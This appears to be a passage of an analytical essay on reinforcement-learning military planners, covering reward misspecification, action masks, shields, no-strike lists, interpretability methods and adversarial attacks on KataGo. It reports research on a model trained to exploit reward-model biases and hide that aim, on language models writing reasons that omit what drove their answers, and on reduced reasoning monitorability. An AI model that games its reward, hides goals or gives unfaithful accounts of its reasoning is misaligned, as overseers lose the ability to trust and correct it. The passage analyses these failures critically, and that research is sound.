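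A person choosing among the five variants by score would pick the one with the shorter horizon, which killed nobody. The only variant that killed anyone scored 2.04, but that score is not directly comparable with the others because the variant neither earned nor lost points for individual soldiers. Corbett judged that none of the five achieved the ratio of enemy killed to friendly survivors that would count as success.

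A reward function is misspecified if it gives high scores to behaviour its designers do not want. In this case, the designers could instead reward net progress, say with 1 point multiplied by the share of the starting distance that the squad has covered. The squad could then never earn more than 1 point for approaching, however many steps it took. Corbett proposes to start training from the leader's own plan and discusses two methods, neither of which he has tested yet. One imitates the plan and does not use the reward table in the same way. The other combines the plan with the table and would therefore keep the approach bonus unless somebody changed it.

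### Reading the objective and predicting the behaviour

AGAMOTTO's eight-line objective is very easy to read, but an officer could understand every line and still expect the squad to attack. Careful reading helps, since anyone who multiplies the approach bonus by the number of steps can spot the problem before training starts. The version also matters. Corbett's text mentions a small penalty for every step, which would have offset some or all of the approach bonus, but the reward table does not include it.

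Not every weight is so important. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested reward functions for simulated people who point at targets or follow them with one arm. Changing the weight on distance by a factor of up to a thousand had hardly any effect as long as the reward did not also include physical effort. In the tracking task, however, smaller bonuses worked better, probably because the simulated person could collect the bonus many times in one trial. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to a weight's effect, which also depends on how often the system can earn the reward and what else it could do instead.

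Very different weights can also express nearly the same preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had software learn the weights for a spacecraft-landing game several times, from different random starting points, and measured how well each result agreed with the intended ranking of flights. In eight of these runs, the agreement ranged only from 0.82 to 0.88, but the weight on a safe landing ranged from about 9 to 99. Some of that is a difference of scale, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. But scale cannot explain why speed had a positive weight in two runs and a negative one in six. Someone who read one of the two positive weights might wrongly conclude that the system preferred fast landings.

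The best evidence that a stated objective can fail to predict behaviour comes from a planner that takes readable commands as input. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to follow 16 commands in a simple war game. The commands include HEAVY (build heavy units), OFFENSE (attack) and HARASS (send workers forward to disrupt the enemy). Each command had a test that the program could compute from the state of the game, and training increased the pressure to satisfy any command that succeeded less than 80 percent of the time. By the end, all 16 succeeded between 75 and 100 percent of the time.

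Leenders and colleagues then tested whether the commands affected what the units did. They froze the policy, brought it to a point in the middle of a game and issued either a reference set of commands or the same set with one command changed. They measured the units' behavior in 134 games against three opponents.

| Command | What they measured | Reference | With the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAVY | Share of heavy units among new ones | 0% | 100% |
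| GROW | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| OFFENSE | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

OFFENSE did not move the army forward and HARASS did not send more workers into the enemy's half, although each had passed its test 79 percent of the time in training. One reason is that the program issued OFFENSE only when it already had an army, mostly when the test was easy to pass. When the experimenters set up games with six units, the army passed the OFFENSE test all 8 times, but it advanced just as far under every other posture command, including DEFENSE. The high success rate showed that the army was often in the commanded position, but did not establish that the command had moved it there.

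The commands that did work could decide a game. Against one opponent, the policy won all 8 games with light units and lost all 8 from the same position with heavy ones. Leenders and colleagues trained the system only once, so another run might produce a different list of commands that work, but their method would still apply. A buyer could ask the vendor of a military planner to run the same scenario twice, moving only the slider, and show which orders changed.

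### Can a weighted sum express proportionality?

Some lawyers would object to the slider even if it worked perfectly. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce the legal assessment of proportionality to a computation and push aside the judgement it requires, though she grants that they can sometimes help protect civilians. Her later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), traces the practice of quantifying such judgements to the Vietnam War and argues that relying too much on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal.

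The three plans illustrate her concern. At w = 0.9, A scores 4.6, B 2.85 and C 4, so the software recommends the plan with six expected deaths. A weighted sum has no point at which deaths become excessive, because a large enough gain can make up for any number of them. It also requires somebody to express the military gain as a number. Deaths can be counted, but it is unclear what unit would measure military gain. Deaths are also only part of the harm that Dorsey wants commanders to consider.

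A commander who picks A over C accepts six expected deaths for six extra units of gain, whether or not anybody writes down a weight. A written weight lets a lawyer challenge the trade-off before an attack. Hayes and colleagues argue that if the weight stays hidden in a reward function, engineers end up making a decision that belongs to others. They give the example of a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot has a single score, it can report that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, but the owner learns very little from that. With separate goals, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the estimate or the priority.

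This reply is convincing against hidden weights, but visible numbers can also distort judgement. Dorsey's example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. Formally, the number only determined who had to decide, but an officer might come to treat any strike below it as acceptable.

The two sides partly agree. Hayes and colleagues also reject a single score for many ethical questions, and for decision support they would have the user choose from a set of good options. A screen could show the gain and expected deaths for options A, B and C without combining them into one score. The commander would then see B, which no setting of the slider would have produced, and would still have to judge whether its 3.5 expected deaths are excessive for the gain.

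Separate figures still leave out whatever nobody thought to measure. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control system with a single figure for pollution across part of a city. The total looks acceptable, and the designers know to add a separate figure for schools and hospitals only after somebody checks a map and finds high pollution around a school.

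## Action masking and what it can guarantee

Commanders want some limits, such as a ban on striking schools, to hold no matter how large the gain from breaking them. A penalty in a weighted sum cannot ensure this, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. An action mask can, because it is a rule that removes listed actions from the system's choices in a given situation.

### How a mask changes the choice

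A policy network scores every available action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action a = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The program then draws an action at random with these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. To apply the mask, the program looks up which actions the rules forbid in the current situation and replaces their scores with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before computing softmax. A computer rounds exp of that number to zero, so the forbidden actions get zero probability and the others share all of it.

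Suppose a planner scores strike A at 2, strike B at 1, and both observing and holding fire at 0. The rules forbid strike A.

| Action | Score | exp(score) | Probability without mask | Probability with strike A masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 2 | 7.39 | 61% | 0% |
| Strike B | 1 | 2.72 | 22% | 58% |
| Observe | 0 | 1 | 8% | 21% |
| Hold | 0 | 1 | 8% | 21% |

The mask restrains the planner a little, lowering the total chance of a strike from 83 to 58 percent. But it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining actions, so strike B is still 2.7 times as likely as observing. A program that takes the most probable action would switch from always choosing strike A to always choosing strike B. If the commander ruled out strike A because the district is full of civilians, and strike B is two streets away, someone would have to mask strike B too.

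Two programming mistakes can defeat a mask. If the replacement score is only −10, the planner still has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing strike A, which matters in a program that chooses thousands of times a day. If the rules forbid all four actions, they all get the same score, and softmax gives each one, including strike A, a 25 percent chance. Programmers should therefore always permit at least one harmless action, such as holding fire. An inspector can find both mistakes in the code but would probably never notice them in the planner's ordinary output.

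### Training with a mask and removing it

The standard account of masks comes from game research. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) asked whether training still works when a mask restricts the network's choices. Many training methods rely on a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to shift each action's score to earn more reward. In their example, four actions have equal scores and the program earns 1 point for taking the first. Without a mask, the gradient is 0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. With the third action masked, the gradient is 0.67 for the first action, 0 for the third, and −0.33 for each of the other two.

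Their proof that this is a valid gradient relies on the mask either leaving a score alone or replacing it with a constant. Both operations have a well-defined slope, so the masked probabilities still depend smoothly on the network's weights, and the policy gradient theorem applies to them. Training therefore improves the masked policy, which is the one in use. But the zero in the third place of the gradient means that training does not directly change the forbidden action's score. Training behind a mask would likewise not directly lower the planner's score of 2 for strike A.

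Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties for invalid commands in a small strategy game where a program commands workers to harvest resources. A randomly chosen square holds a unit that can take orders about one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map, and about one time in 290 on a 24 × 24 map. They tried four penalties, from 0 to 1 point, and repeated every test four times. They counted a score of 40 as solving the task.

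| Map | Best score with a penalty | Score with a mask | Score after removing the mask | Commands per game to an invalid unit, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

With a mask, the programs found their first reward within 0.1 percent of the training time on every map. Programs trained with penalties needed between 1.6 and 3.4 percent to find theirs on the 10 × 10 map. Most of the penalised programs learned to avoid invalid commands, but on the larger maps they learned almost nothing else.

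When Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off after training, the programs still did some useful work, and on the larger maps they did far better than the penalised ones. But in games of at most 200 steps, they wasted most of their commands because they had never needed to learn which ones were invalid.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why training without a mask goes wrong. Suppose a program must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Every attempt to descend in the corridor fails, so training lowers the score of "descend". Because the network uses the same weights everywhere, the score also falls at the staircase, which the program has not yet reached. For a simplified network that starts with n equally likely actions, they prove that the probability of descending at the staircase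 is at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where K is the sum of the decreases in the score that carry over from the corridor. With four actions and K = 3, the probability falls from 25 percent to at most about 1.2 percent.

A mask prevents this, but then nothing in training requires the network to recognize a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which actions are valid. When they replaced the true mask with these predictions, the score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. That is a good result for a game, but a predicted mask can be wrong, so it cannot guarantee that the network never takes an invalid action.

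A military planning system trained with an action mask would likewise depend on it. If an update or a broken data link prevents the list of forbidden targets from loading, the system may recommend attacks it never learned to avoid. The software should stop all strike recommendations when the list fails to load.

Most research on action masking concerns commands that cannot work. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses masks in a StarCraft II combat benchmark to remove attacks on enemies that are dead or out of range. An unlawful strike, however, can succeed and earn points, so a planner without a mask may well learn to prefer it.

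### Masks built from human knowledge

A mask can also contain advice. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations*, let a rule of thumb suggest an action and permit only actions within a distance M of it. If a staff's rule suggests six interceptors and M is 2, the planner may choose any number from four to eight. Stappert and colleagues tested masks on three industrial problems. In a car paint shop, masks based on rules of thumb led to considerably better schedules. Without a mask, the program never learned to manage peaks in electricity demand when it could switch equipment off only a limited number of times. But masks that were too strict kept programs from finding better solutions.

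They give two ways to combine masks. Under the first, both masks must permit an action. The second ranks the masks and applies the lower one only in situations where the higher one forbids nothing. Ranking would be dangerous for legal limits. If an ammunition rule ranked above a rule protecting hospitals, the hospital rule would stop applying whenever the ammunition rule forbade even one weapon. Legal limits therefore have to apply together with every other mask.

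To follow a rule such as "do not attack hospitals", software must also be able to recognize a hospital. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) studied this step in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* using puzzles, including a Sudoku whose digits are images of handwriting. One network reads the digits, a logic circuit excludes impossible readings such as two numbers in one cell, and the program masks every move that would break the rules given the most likely reading. Across 16 tasks, the program still broke a rule in 0.1 to 6.1 percent of training games, while a standard method without masks did so in 15 to 100 percent. Some of the program's violations came early, before the reading network had learned much. The logic circuit only ensures that a reading is consistent, so if the network mistakes a 3 for a 5, the program will apply the rules using the wrong digit.

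The name "mask" can also mislead buyers, because it doesn't always refer to masking actions. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) masks parts of the reward instead. Its programs play Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards, and learn separate values for winning, lying, challenging and provoking false challenges. A user can change the weight on each value after training. When Keane and colleagues gave lying a negative weight, the share of lies fell to nearly zero and the program won almost as often as before.

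Strategy masking can guarantee at most "nearly zero" lying, because the program can still lie and will do so when a lie is valuable enough. Suppose a lie scores 6 points towards winning and 1 point for being a lie, while an honest move scores 4 points towards winning. With a weight of −1 on lying, the lie still leads by 5 to 4, and the program becomes honest only when the weight falls below −2. Strategy masking is therefore an adjustable objective, and a vendor who offers it as a hard limit is promising too much.

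### Shields

An ordinary mask looks up whether an action is forbidden now, while a runtime shield uses a model of the surroundings to calculate what the action may lead to. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Suppose a patrol robot that enters an alley has a 10 percent chance of ending up in a crowded courtyard, where even the safest driving leads to a collision 60 percent of the time. If the alley is otherwise safe, the risk of entering it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent, so a shield with a 5 percent threshold would forbid it.

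A pre-shield gives the system a mask of permitted actions before the system chooses. A post-shield checks the action after the system has chosen it and replaces it if it is too risky. The difference matters in the example of the two strikes. If a post-shield replaces strike A with holding fire, the probability of holding rises from 8 to 69 percent and strike B stays at 22 percent. If it instead substitutes the planner's highest-valued permitted action, an option Pranger and Könighofer mention, strike B rises to 83 percent. A buyer should therefore ask what the software does after it blocks a strike.

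A shield's mathematical guarantees hold only for the model. Someone has to build that model and write a function that translates each observation into one of the model's states, and if either is wrong, the calculated risk is wrong too. When every action exceeds the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield still permits the least risky one.

Small risks can also add up. A system that takes a separate 5 percent risk ten times has about a 40 percent chance of causing harm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though every step met the threshold. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this with a risk budget, which limits the risk over the whole task. At each step, the system assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. The paper proves that any policy that follows this rule and chooses actions based on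 the current state and remaining budget stays within the original limit.

### A no-strike list as a mask

A mask guarantees that the system will not take a listed action in a situation that the software classifies as covered. If the mask forbids action a in situation ŝ, the probability of a in ŝ is zero. Here ŝ is the situation as the software has recorded it, which may differ from the real one.

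Within those bounds, the guarantee holds regardless of what the network has learned or how much reward it predicts from a strike, and people can rely on it without understanding the network. A tester can check the mask by entering each listed site in turn and confirming that the planner cannot propose an attack on it, whereas an audit of past recommendations can only estimate how often violations occur.

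Armed forces keep no-strike lists of places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Used as a mask, the list would remove every strike on a listed site, or within a set distance of one, from the software's options. Suppose a town has 200 protected sites, the list contains 190 of them, and the software matches 98 percent of those to the right building. The mask then protects about 186 sites, leaving 14 exposed.

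A mask may fail to protect a site whose label is wrong or outdated. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, but had not officially admitted harming civilians. Two unnamed sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. According to The New York Times (2026), investigators have also examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. A mask that blocks strikes on schools would not protect a school listed as a barracks in the database, whether a person or a program had made the error.

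The title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates that the school had been online for years, so the correct label may have been easy to find. Perception errors are harder to foresee when a network makes them, but checking the age of a record requires no perception. A mask could block every strike on a target that nobody has verified within, say, a year. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources said the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old data, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If they are right, the alerts still left officials able to proceed with the strike, which a mask would have blocked. Such a mask would be a severe restriction at the start of a war,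 when many records are old.

Some rules cannot be reduced to a list because applying them takes judgement. A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters use it to attack, but somebody has to assess whether the conditions for that are met. A mask can forbid all strikes on hospitals, which is stricter than the law, and leave any exception to a commander. It can also enforce a limit on expected deaths, but it cannot determine whether the harm from a particular strike would be excessive, because that depends on what the strike would achieve.

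A series of permitted strikes can also cause the harm the list is meant to prevent. Suppose a planner attacks a power station, a fuel depot and a road bridge on successive days. None is on the list, but together the strikes leave a hospital without electricity, generator fuel or a way to receive supplies. A mask could catch this if it kept a record of earlier strikes and had a rule about what the hospital depends on. A shield could also catch it if its model included the hospital's supplies. Both methods require someone to have identified the dependency beforehand.

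Lists are incomplete because people move. If families shelter in a warehouse overnight, it will not be on the list in the morning. The staff could reverse the rule and let the planner attack only objects that somebody has approved. A missing entry would then lead to a missed military opportunity rather than deaths. This is feasible for fixed targets but much harder for vehicles that appear without warning.

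The mask must also cover every kind of order that can lead to an attack. COA-GPT's `attack_move_unit` order names only a destination, so a mask that covers only named targets would allow it, even if the route led past enemy soldiers at a hospital gate.

Finally, the guarantee holds only while the entry stays on the list. Deleting that one line restores strike A to 61 percent at once, because the planner still gives it a score of 2. The deletion takes seconds and looks the same whether a lawyer has corrected an error or a hurried officer wants the target back. An armed force could require two people to approve each deletion, record their names and reasons, and notify the commander. Additions need a record too, because a needless entry can remove the option that would have harmed the fewest people.

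### Masking the officer's options

Software can also restrict a person's choices. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), where 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game. The map had 100 tiles of forest, some of them burning. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread partly at random. An AI system trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the program greyed out the low-scoring ones so that players could not select them.

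The number of actions on the menu depends on a parameter ε between 0 and 1. The program rescales the scores so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then offers every action within ε of the best. It also adds a small random bonus to all but the best action, which makes it easier to search for a good ε. At ε = 1 players can choose any action, and when ε is close to 0 they are usually offered only the action the AI scores highest.

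At the best setting, players scored 29.65 percent better than players without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI alone. Settings around 0.1 worked well, so the best menus excluded anything the AI rated much below its first choice. The gain over the AI is small but statistically significant, which shows that the players contributed something. Unlike earlier systems, which gave advice that people could ignore, a restricted menu can help people who don't know when to follow the AI.

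Whether such a menu would give an officer more control depends on what the officer needs to decide. If the aim is settled and the hard part is pursuing it, a good menu prevents blunders and still leaves a real choice. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, control improves when the officer and the program together respond more reliably to the relevant reasons, even if the officer has fewer options.

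But the officer can no longer correct the scores used to build the menu. After rescaling, the planner's scores for strike A, strike B, observing and holding are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. With ε = 0.6, and leaving aside the tiny random bonus, the officer sees only strikes A and B. If a no-strike list first removes strike A, the remaining scores become 1, 0 and 0, and the officer sees only strike B. In both cases the software has already removed the options not to strike, so the officer can choose at most where to strike.

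Unlike a no-strike list, a score-based menu cannot be inspected in advance, because what it leaves out depends on how the network rates each new situation. A menu for targeting should therefore always include holding fire and asking for more information, whatever their scores. A button that shows all the options would let officers choose any of them, but officers would again have to judge when to trust the AI, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would do that.

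There are other reasons not to expect a 30 percent improvement in a headquarters. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a "toy" and say that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety and fairness. The game has one aim that everyone accepts, and the score fully measures it. The researchers could choose ε by comparing the results of hundreds of games at each setting, but no armed force can repeat a war that way. They also chose the ε that gave the best average score, which could hide a rare disaster. Unlike the fire in the game, an enemy could learn which options the software usually drops and plan around them.

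## Why internal representations remain hard to interpret

A no-strike list works regardless of what the planner's network has learned, so it does not explain why the planner scored strike A at 2. The score comes from the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. The network's owner can print all the weights and activations, but they come without labels, and people cannot label them by examining the units one at a time.

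### Three concepts in two dimensions

Artificial neural networks spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts. In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Biological neurons can also respond to more than one concept. Neuroscientists call a neuron that represents a single concept a grandmother cell. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recount that researchers found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same sitcom.

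Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours in two dimensions. The same numbers can also describe a tiny targeting network with two units and three concepts.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Civilians | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For each scene, the network adds up the rows for whatever is present. If unit 1 reads 0.5, that could mean a launcher with a truck, a launcher with civilians, or a launcher at half strength, so unit 1 has no single meaning.

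To read a concept back, one multiplies the two unit values by the concept's own row, adds the products and turns negative sums into zero. A launcher with civilians gives the values 0.5 and −0.87. The readings are then

- launcher: (0.5 × 1) + (−0.87 × 0) = 0.5
- civilians: (0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87) ≈ 0.5
- truck: (0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × 0.87) ≈ −1, which becomes 0

If two of the three concepts are present, the right two come back at half strength. But if all three are present at full strength, their rows add up to zero and the scene looks empty. A launcher at one-third strength on open ground gives the same two activations as a full-strength launcher with a truck and civilians at two-thirds strength around it, so anyone who had only the activations could not tell these two scenes apart.

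Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most scenes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many concepts can be present together before they can no longer be read back correctly. For a layer with d units and n concepts, ignoring constant factors, reading back succeeds for almost all random combinations of up to d / log n concepts, but it succeeds for every combination only up to √d concepts. With 10,000 units and a million concepts, those limits are roughly 700 and 100. An enemy who can arrange what the sensors detect can look for combinations between those two sizes that cause reading back to fail.

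*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the first clear demonstration of superposition in small artificial networks but left open how far it applied to real ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues now see ample evidence of it in trained systems. For example, the representation of the word "tie" combines a direction for clothing with one for competition results.

### Information that the network does not use

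Even if an inspector overcomes these difficulties and finds the direction for "civilians" in a planning model's activations, the model may not use that direction to produce its plan. Changing the activations along that direction may then have no effect on the plan.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that, in networks that count the objects in a picture, the information researchers can read from the activations may differ from the information that affects the answer. In the last layer, the researchers could read the count accurately from the activations that belonged to the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another picture did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, they could recover little about the count, but replacing the activations there changed the answer. An inspector who relies only on what is readable could therefore reassure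 a commander about a planner that ignores civilians, or raise a false alarm about one that takes them into account.

### What the main methods show and miss

Saliency maps, the most familiar method, colour an image by how much each part contributed to the network's output. An analyst might see the label "rocket launcher" with the back of a vehicle highlighted. The standard check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned and should therefore change the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that two older methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), maps from two popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, kept a structural correlation of about 0.86 with the originals after full randomisation. Both methods cut the image into patches along its visible edges, so the vehicle's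 outline on the map comes from the photograph. The ranking of the patches did change, so the maps carry some information about the network, but an analyst can easily mistake a tidy outline for understanding. Even an accurate map shows only where the network responded, so if the highlighted area contains both a launch tube and its shadow, the map doesn't show which one the network used.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from a planner's activations whether civilians are present, the activations contain that information, but the probe cannot establish that the planner uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into features and ranked them separately by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's output. Many of the features that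 mattered to the probe had little effect on the output. A smaller set influenced both, and those features are better evidence of what the model uses.

Probes can detect only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, is meant to remove this limit. Researchers then name each entry based on the inputs that activate it most. In the example above, the autoencoder would have to discover the three directions from many pairs of numbers, without labels.

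Recent tests of sparse autoencoders have been discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Reproducing the data is easier than finding its true features because different parts can give the same sum, as 7 + 5 and 9 + 3 both give 12. They also used activations from real models to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some components at random.

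| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the entries look | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing entries | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained versions may still have learned something, but these tests can hardly detect it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30 percent of the entries recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. An inspector who found an entry for "civilians" in one autoencoder might not find it in the retrained one.

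Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how concepts lead to an output. They replace parts of the model with more readable components and graph which features contributed to which. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines a link's strength as the activity of the first feature multiplied by its influence on the second, so a feature with activity 2 and influence 0.3 contributes 0.6. Such a graph comes closer to a reason than a heat map does, since it might run from "children" through "school" to "do not strike".

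But the graph describes the replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, warns that a graph can be consistent with itself and still mispredict the original model, and checks for this by switching off features in the original. Also, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, most current methods explain how a model produces one specific token, which is a word or piece of a word. A plan with 16 orders may contain several hundred tokens, each of which would need its own graph.

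Findings from the other methods need to be tested by causal intervention, in which researchers change or remove an internal activation and observe whether the output changes. If removing the representation of "civilians" leaves every recommendation the same, the planner was not using it. A changed output shows that the activation matters, but not whether it carries reliable information about civilians or merely passes on an intermediate signal. According to the review, an analysis can also find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. If a planner avoids schools partly because of their playgrounds and partly because of a map label, disabling the playground pathway may change little, and the inspector may wrongly conclude that playgrounds never mattered.

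### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a method that avoids some of these problems for language models. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the activations would alter the model's tendency to produce each word, now or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The average is then used to convert activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

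The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its own scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's internal list even on unrelated questions, but never in that of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether such words affect behaviour, and their results are better evidence than a probe alone could provide. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reflect on ethical principles when asked. Its dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When they removed the directions for 176 ethics-related words, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal had no effect in the untrained model.

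Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It lists single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it does not show how the words relate to each other. A list with "hospital", "strike" and "avoid" would fit a plan to avoid striking the hospital, but also a plan to strike it and avoid the air defences. Well-practised computations can bypass the representations the lens reads, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model. In its present form, the lens also requires a model that produces words. A planner that was trained by reinforcement learning and outputs only map positions has no vocabulary to list.

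### Written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasons before or after an answer, so reading those reasons seems to be a shortcut to understanding how the model reached it. On hard problems, this text should contain some of the real reasoning, because a model has a fixed number of layers. A calculation too long for them has to continue through the text, where the model can read its own intermediate results. This argument does not apply when the model can make a choice within its layers, because it can then write the reasons afterwards.

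Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by adding information that could influence its answer and checking whether its explanation mentions that information. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 40 of 100 files. Testers add a note to each file saying that a senior officer favours the strike, and the model then recommends a strike in 70. If only 6 of the explanations mention the note, at least 24 of the 30 additional recommendations have explanations that omit what changed the answer.

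Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of a new answer that committed the model to the option it had rejected. In 88 percent of cases, the model went on to generate arguments for that option. These arguments cannot have been the reason for the choice, because the experimenters had made it. Right after the forced choice, the word "BUT" was strongly active inside the model, though its output almost never included an objection.

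When the forced beginning contained a factual error or an obviously wrong statement about somebody else's preference, the model argued for it only 3 percent of the time. It was much more likely to defend a forced beginning on trade-offs, and choosing between courses of action is often a trade-off. An officer can still use the model's written reasons by checking each claim, but should not assume that they explain the recommendation.

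*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* proposes detecting unfaithful reasoning by comparing the text with traced circuits, but the problem remains that the circuits come from an approximate replacement of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect the model's behaviour from evidence such as its written reasoning.

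### The blind spot in Go

Go programs show that people can miss a program's flaws even when they can read every output. Each move is a stone on a visible board, and the rules are fixed. KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) described a serious weakness in KataGo that, as far as they could establish, nobody had exploited before.

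The researchers found the weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, with about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is a superhuman level. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

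KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning. In the games it lost, that estimate was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An officer who saw such a figure next to a recommendation would have had no warning of the failure.

After the adversary revealed the problem, Wang and colleagues looked for it inside the network. They compared the activations for two boards that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activations of a few groups of units differed clearly at layer 26, but earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Training against the attack changed the same groups. These findings are a useful clue, but the researchers knew which boards to compare only because of the adversary.

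KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a newer version. Wang and colleagues found that new adversaries did much better, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with later versions of KataGo.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attack's win rate |
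|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research version after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small inside group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same research version | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |

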